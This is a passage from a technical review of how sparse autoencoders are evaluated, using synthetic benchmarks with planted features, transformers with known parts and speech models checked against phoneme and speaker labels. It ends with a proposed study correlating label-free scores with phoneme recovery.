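The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because the researchers believe that SAEs for real language models are also too small to hold everything. They compare latents with features in two ways. The first uses directions. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ that of feature $i$, both of length 1, an algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

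$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \big|\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{d}_i\big|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features.

For the other comparison, the scorer matches each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to its own, then measures how well the latent's firing detects that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is on, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Suppose "animal" is on in 100 samples, 40 of which are about dogs, and the "animal" latent fires only on the other 60, while a "dog" latent fires on the 40 about dogs. The "animal" latent's precision is 100% and its recall 60%, so its F-score is 75%. This is feature absorption, which the scorer can measure here for every latent without a list of words beginning with "s". Several latents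 can match the same feature, so the benchmark also reports how many different features the latents cover.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both comparisons, with an F-score of up to about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision, and no setting brought both close to 100%. Scores also varied much more between designs than between repeated runs, which is seldom true of SAEBench.

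The earlier comparison somewhat favours the ordinary probes, which scored 0.974. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each probe to maximise its F-score, but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero. Tuning thresholds for the latents too might close some of the gap.

Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time: it takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. It reconstructed activations better than any other design but did badly at finding features. As the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, the other designs reconstructed activations less well, as expected. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its latents matched the features less and less. It was evidently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the data. On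 a real language model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

### Is the artificial model a fair test?

Real activations may not look like this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be single directions, that they simplified the correlations and hierarchies among features, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They also don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features overlap, so they had to guess the settings.

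They reply that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, which is true of this data by construction, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns known from language models, including the strong latents and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of ordinary probes.

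The reply works only if the artificial data is easier than real data in every way that matters, and their calculations suggest it isn't. A typical feature in the benchmark has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate this is roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But in a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than that. A trained network might also arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less than random ones would. So an SAE could fail on the benchmark because of overlaps that a large model doesn't have.

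Success on artificial data may not carry over either, since the ranking of designs depends on the details of the experiment. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each feature. With 100 active latents, TopK averaged 0.825 and Matryoshka came last with 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both of which beat it in Korznikov and colleagues' study.

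Dictionary size may explain the disagreement. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, four features would have to share each latent, which would limit the average similarity to roughly 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues must therefore have used a much larger dictionary to reach 0.825. The general latents that Matryoshka training encourages are probably more useful when the dictionary is too small for all the specific ones.

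### Networks with known parts

Planted features supply the missing labels, but they are numbers generated by a program, and no network computes with them. A more realistic test would use a working network whose internal steps are known.

Tracr does this by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know exactly what each component does. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the resulting networks are poor test subjects because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method could do well on them and fail on any network that learned from data.

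Gupta and colleagues therefore used Tracr's programs as a plan for training more natural networks. They ran the new network on two inputs and copied the activation of one component from the second run into the first. They made the same swap in the program and trained the network to match the program's answer. They also swapped components that correspond to nothing in the program, and penalised the network if its output changed. Without this penalty, parts of the network outside the planned circuit (the set of components that together carry out the task) still influenced the answer. The collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

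When the team tested on known circuits, ACDC, which searches for a circuit by intervening on connections, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons had relied mainly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and had shown no clear winner. The way the networks were trained may have influenced the team's result, because it left them with very small gradients, and Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients while ACDC doesn't.

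*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 of these circuits, so researchers can check a written explanation against the original program. But Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs one small task and has too few features for superposition.

A better test for SAEs is a network that learns from real text and still has thousands of known parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. In each layer, the block that processes tokens one at a time has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 strongest can be active for any token. The block's output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known directions, as an SAE assumes. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents, 8 of them active per token, on this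 output and compared its directions with those of the neurons.

They also trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the block's output from its input, so it has to approximate the block's computation instead of reconstructing the vector it was given.

| | Share of variance left unexplained | Average similarity to the closest known direction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

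The SAE explained 96% of the variance but still missed most of the directions by a wide margin. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.25. The transcoder has an advantage because it has almost the same form as the block it imitates. But it also did better when the researchers gave it 4 or 16 active latents, or a different rule for choosing them, so its form is probably not the whole explanation.

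It is less certain that the neurons are features than that they are parts of the computation. As evidence that they are features, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina report an automated interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well, and their inspection of 20 neurons. The ordinary network is a useful comparison, but a high score doesn't prove that each neuron stands for one thing, since the same kind of score was nearly as high for SAEs with partly random directions. If the network splits "animal" across several neurons, an SAE that recovers "animal" as one latent loses points for it.

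### Decoys for latents

Researchers who study a real model often look for latents associated with a label, such as whether a film review is positive. With thousands of latents, some will seem associated by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit how many of these false matches are selected.

Every latent gets a decoy, which is an artificial variable with the same average and spread. The decoy also has the same correlations with all the other latents as the original has. The program builds it from the latents and fresh random noise, without using the labels, so it can't tell us anything about the reviews that the latents don't. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the latents and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the decoy,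 the score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the method uses the lowest threshold $t$ at which

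$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If 50 latents score at least 0.2 and 4 score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 5/50, or 10%. With $q$ = 0.1, the researcher could keep those 50 and expect at most about 5 of them to be false.

Enkhbayar took an SAE for Pythia-70M and kept the 512 latents most active on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With $q$ = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them.

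The 10% limit is less secure than it sounds, because it assumes that the decoys imitate the latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if the latents followed a bell curve, but SAE latents are never negative and are usually exactly zero, so the imitation can't be exact. Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, but the method limits false discoveries without counting the relevant latents it misses. It tests whether each latent adds information beyond all the others, so it may reject two latents that both fire on praise, because neither adds much to the other.

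Even a perfect set of decoys would rule out only chance associations. A latent can have a real association with a label without being a feature of the model. It may fire on a word that is common in bad reviews while later layers don't use it, or it may mix two features that both occur in bad reviews. For example, an SAE trained on one of Heap and colleagues' random networks could have a latent for the word "awful". That latent would predict negative reviews, even on new data, because of how people write reviews. It could rightly pass the test although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance, and suggests combining the method with interventions on the model.

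## Sparse autoencoders on speech models, where labels exist

Speech models fall between artificial models with planted features and language models without labels. They learn from real recordings, and for many recordings researchers know which phoneme occurs at each moment and who is speaking. Researchers can train an SAE without these labels, then use the labels to check whether its latents correspond to phonemes or voices. They can also check whether the SAEs that best match the labels get the highest scores on the label-free metrics that people rely on for text models.

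### Whisper and HuBERT, layer by layer

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study of this kind, *AudioSAE*. They trained SAEs on every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Unlike HuBERT, Whisper learned from transcribed speech (680,000 hours). Each SAE had 6,144 latents, eight times the dimension of the activations, with 50 active per frame on average. The SAEs were trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% speech, 45% music and the rest other sounds.

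For HuBERT, they trained a second set of SAEs from a different random seed. They compared latents by when they fire, not by their directions. Two latents counted as the same if the frames on which both fire made up more than half of the frames on which either fires. If each fires on 100 frames, they have to share at least 67. These are the shares of latents with a match in the other SAE:

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
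|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Tested on music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

The paper's summary reports that over 50% of latents are consistent across seeds, but on speech only two of the five layers exceed 50%. A latent that never fired on the 500 test recordings can't have a match, which may explain some of the low figures. The percentages also aren't comparable with those for text models, which came from comparing directions.

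### Which latents match phonemes?

To match latents with sounds, Aparin and colleagues used audiobook recordings that software had aligned with their transcripts. They gave a latent a phoneme's label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the latent fired. They counted a frame as correct if any of its active latents had the right label. In the last layer, 92% of frames were correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

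This scoring is lenient, because a frame has about 50 active latents and only one of them needs the right label. If all 50 had labels picked at random from 40 phonemes, the chance that at least one was right would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{50} \approx 0.72$$

The real chance level is probably lower, since some latents have no majority phoneme and the researchers ignored weak activations. With 20 labelled latents per frame, chance would be 40%. The researchers don't report a chance level or the score of a random dictionary, so it is hard to say how good 92% is. The two SAEs also reached similar scores with very different latents. In the last layer, only 180 of the 6,144 HuBERT latents matched a Whisper latent.

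The labels exposed a weakness in automated descriptions. One latent fired on the sound "ba", but its description was "a man is speaking". The captioning software was trained mainly on music and other sounds, so it missed the phonetic detail.

In a smaller study, *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the last layer of a larger HuBERT. Parra selected the latents whose strength varied most, which requires no labels, and compared them with broad classes of sound. Some responded mainly to affricates, such as "ch", but others fired on every class. The recordings came from TIMIT, which has time-aligned phonetic labels, but Parra used the labels only for charts and averages and gives no overall score for how well the latents matched the classes. The model's developers had fine-tuned this version of HuBERT on transcribed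 speech, so the results may not apply to a model trained only on audio.

### Removing and steering latents

Aparin and colleagues also tested whether the SAE separates vowels, using recordings of five people saying the names of letters. They trained a classifier to recognise vowel letters from the latents, then removed the latents most useful for recognising "A", retraining the classifier as they went. Removing 1,152 latents (19%) almost completely erased "A", while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the latents were gone. The SAE therefore separates the vowels to some extent, but information about each is spread over many latents.

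The number of latents that must be removed depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. The researchers consider this figure too optimistic, because the penalty may keep the classifier from finding information that is still there. In either case, they removed latents from the classifier's input and not from HuBERT, so the experiment can't show whether HuBERT uses them.

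In a further test, the SAE showed no clear advantage over HuBERT's own neurons. A classifier could tell one vowel from the others using only the best one or two SAE latents, but it could also do this using only the best one or two neurons.

The steering experiment did change a model's activations. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 latents that best predicted this mistake and shifted each one in the opposite direction. On three collections of non-speech audio, the average rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%. The share of words that Whisper got wrong on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. (Tripling the strength of the shift nearly eliminated false detections, but Whisper then got 98% of words wrong.)

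A simpler method, steering with a difference in means, reduced false detections only to about 22%. But this comparison may overstate the SAE's advantage, because passing the activations through the SAE without steering had already lowered the rate to about 30%. The simpler method was also still improving at the highest strength tested, with only 5.3% of words wrong, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

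### Do label-free scores agree with labels?

Several other studies report a label-free score next to one based on labels, and the results conflict.

The closest agreement comes from Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, who trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Their label-free score measures whether the four clips that best represent a latent resemble one another more than the four that represent it least. Their label-based score measures how well the names they gave to latents match the labels in a collection of sounds. Both scores put seven setups in exactly the same order, but this is weak evidence for two reasons:

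- Both scores depend on the same model, CLAP, to judge similarity, so they could share its mistakes.
- The seven setups include only three different SAEs, each from a different layer. One setup had no SAE, and the other three reused one of the SAEs with a different way of choosing clips.

*Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement between explained variance and monosemanticity (how far a latent responds to one thing only). The study covered seven audio encoders, using both SAEs and transcoders that predict one layer from the layer before. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer ($R^2$ = 0.998), yet in a small version of Whisper, the study found no routes between layers that were specific to a single class of sound. Across all the stored transitions, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity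 was 0.123, so explained variance accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in monosemanticity. The correlation mixes different models and layers, so it doesn't rule out a closer relationship among SAEs trained on the same layer.

They also found that latents can be unstable even when the overall activation is stable. When they corrupted the audio, the small Whisper's overall activations kept roughly the same direction, but the latents that a classifier used stopped firing. The small Whisper's score fell more than any other encoder's.

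In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at six levels of sparsity on four audio models, including HuBERT, using ten hours of singing. Their labels were properties such as pitch and loudness, which software can compute directly from a recording. One of their scores, completeness, is high when a few latents are enough to predict a property. As they allowed fewer active latents, reconstruction generally got worse and completeness improved. They note that this is expected, because the same information has to fit into fewer latents. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would therefore tend to favour those with lower completeness.

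Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) come closest to a systematic comparison in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*. They scored many SAEs of three designs, trained on vectors that represent a speaker's voice, with both label-free and label-based measures, and used a task-based measure called typicality as the reference. They single out MI-DCI, a label-based score in the same family as completeness, for agreeing with typicality. This helps researchers who have labelled voices, but it doesn't give anyone a score to use on a text model.

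### Phonemes and speakers favour different SAEs

The choice of labels can reverse a ranking. Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, trained SAEs with 20 combinations of dictionary size and number of active latents on each of three speech models. They then used the latents as input for six tasks. These are the results for WavLM with 4,608 latents:

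| Active latents per frame | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers identified correctly (%) | 58.1 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Phone error rate (%) | 6.50 | 5.19 | 4.77 | 4.67 |

Of the four SAEs, the one with 32 active latents is the best for speaker identification and the worst for phoneme recognition, and the reverse is true of the one with 256. No label-free score could match both rankings. With HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at this dictionary size, phoneme recognition was again best with 256 active latents, but speaker identification was best with 64.

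These tasks train a new network on all the latents at once, so they don't test single latents. Peng and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the latents and each set of labels. The estimate always rose with the number of active latents, even for speakers, where accuracy usually peaked with only a few active. It adds up the information in each latent as if the latents were independent. For phonemes it comes to roughly 100 to 275 bits, but identifying one of 39 phonemes takes at most 5.3 bits, so the estimate must count the same information many times, which makes it a poor guide even though it uses gold labels.

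### Ranking the same SAEs twice

None of these studies took a large set of SAEs and correlated their rankings on label-free scores with their ranking on phoneme recovery. It would be fairly simple to do this with perhaps 100 SAEs trained on one layer of HuBERT, varying the design, dictionary size, number of active latents and random seed. The set should include the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues recommend as baselines. The choice of layer also matters, since *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that using an audio model's final layer lost at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of model and task.

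The label-free scores would be the ones that researchers use on text models, such as reconstruction error, agreement between seeds and the intruder test. For phoneme recovery, the scorer could find the latent that best detects each phoneme and average the F-scores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \max_j F(j,p)$$

Here $P$ is the number of phonemes and $F(j,p)$ is the F-score of latent $j$ as a detector of phoneme $p$. To avoid rewarding chance matches, the scorer should choose the latents on one set of speakers and compute the F-scores on another. Unlike the test in *AudioSAE*, this measure penalises a latent for firing on the wrong phonemes.

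If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of SAE number $i$, and there are $n$ SAEs without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose reconstruction ranks five SAEs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and phoneme recovery ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by one, so $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five SAEs would be far too few in practice. With 20, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8, and with 100 the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.6.

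The researcher should also compute the correlation within groups of SAEs that have the same number of active latents. Otherwise the correlation could mostly reflect sparsity, which affects both reconstruction and the label-based scores. Repeating the analysis with speaker labels would show whether a label-free score tracks the dictionary's general quality or only how well it represents phonemes.

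A label-free score that did well on speech would still need testing on text, where the features may be more numerous and less evenly distributed. It would be hard to justify using a score on text if it had failed on speech, unless phonemes were the wrong standard to judge it by.

### What if the model doesn't use phonemes?

Phonemes are linguists' categories, and HuBERT may use broader or finer ones, in which case a correct SAE would get a low score.

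Suppose HuBERT has one feature for the sounds "b", "d" and "g", which are equally common. A latent that recovers this feature perfectly has a recall of 100% for "b" but a precision of 33%, so its F-score is 50%. Under the majority rule in *AudioSAE*, it would get no label. Suppose the model also has 12 features for one vowel, each for a different set of neighbouring sounds, much as HuBERT's clusters divide phonemes by context. A latent that recovers one of them has a precision of 100% but a recall of about 8%, so its F-score is 15%.

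There is evidence for units of both kinds. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied speech models across 96 languages and found directions for properties that many phonemes share, such as voicing. Subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" gives a voicing direction, and adding that direction to "p" produces "b". Scaling the direction produces a continuum of voicing, which a phoneme label can't describe.

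Models also keep distinctions that phonemes leave out. English speakers say the "p" in "pin" with a puff of air that is missing in "spin", but both count as the same phoneme. *Probing Self-supervised Speech Models for Phonetic and Phonemic Information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of contrast and found that speech models represent both the physical differences and the more abstract phonemic ones from their early layers. *LISE* (2026) points out that categorical speaker labels also can't capture traits such as breathiness or roughness, and judges its components with a listening test instead.

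Finer labels would reduce this problem. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses a published table of phonological properties to compute a direction for each property in a speech model. An evaluator could compare an SAE's latents with these directions as well as with phonemes. If an SAE did badly on phonemes but well on voicing and similar properties, the phoneme labels would be the more likely cause of the bad result. If a latent matched neither, the evaluator could add its direction to the model's activations, turn the result back into sound and listen for a consistent change.
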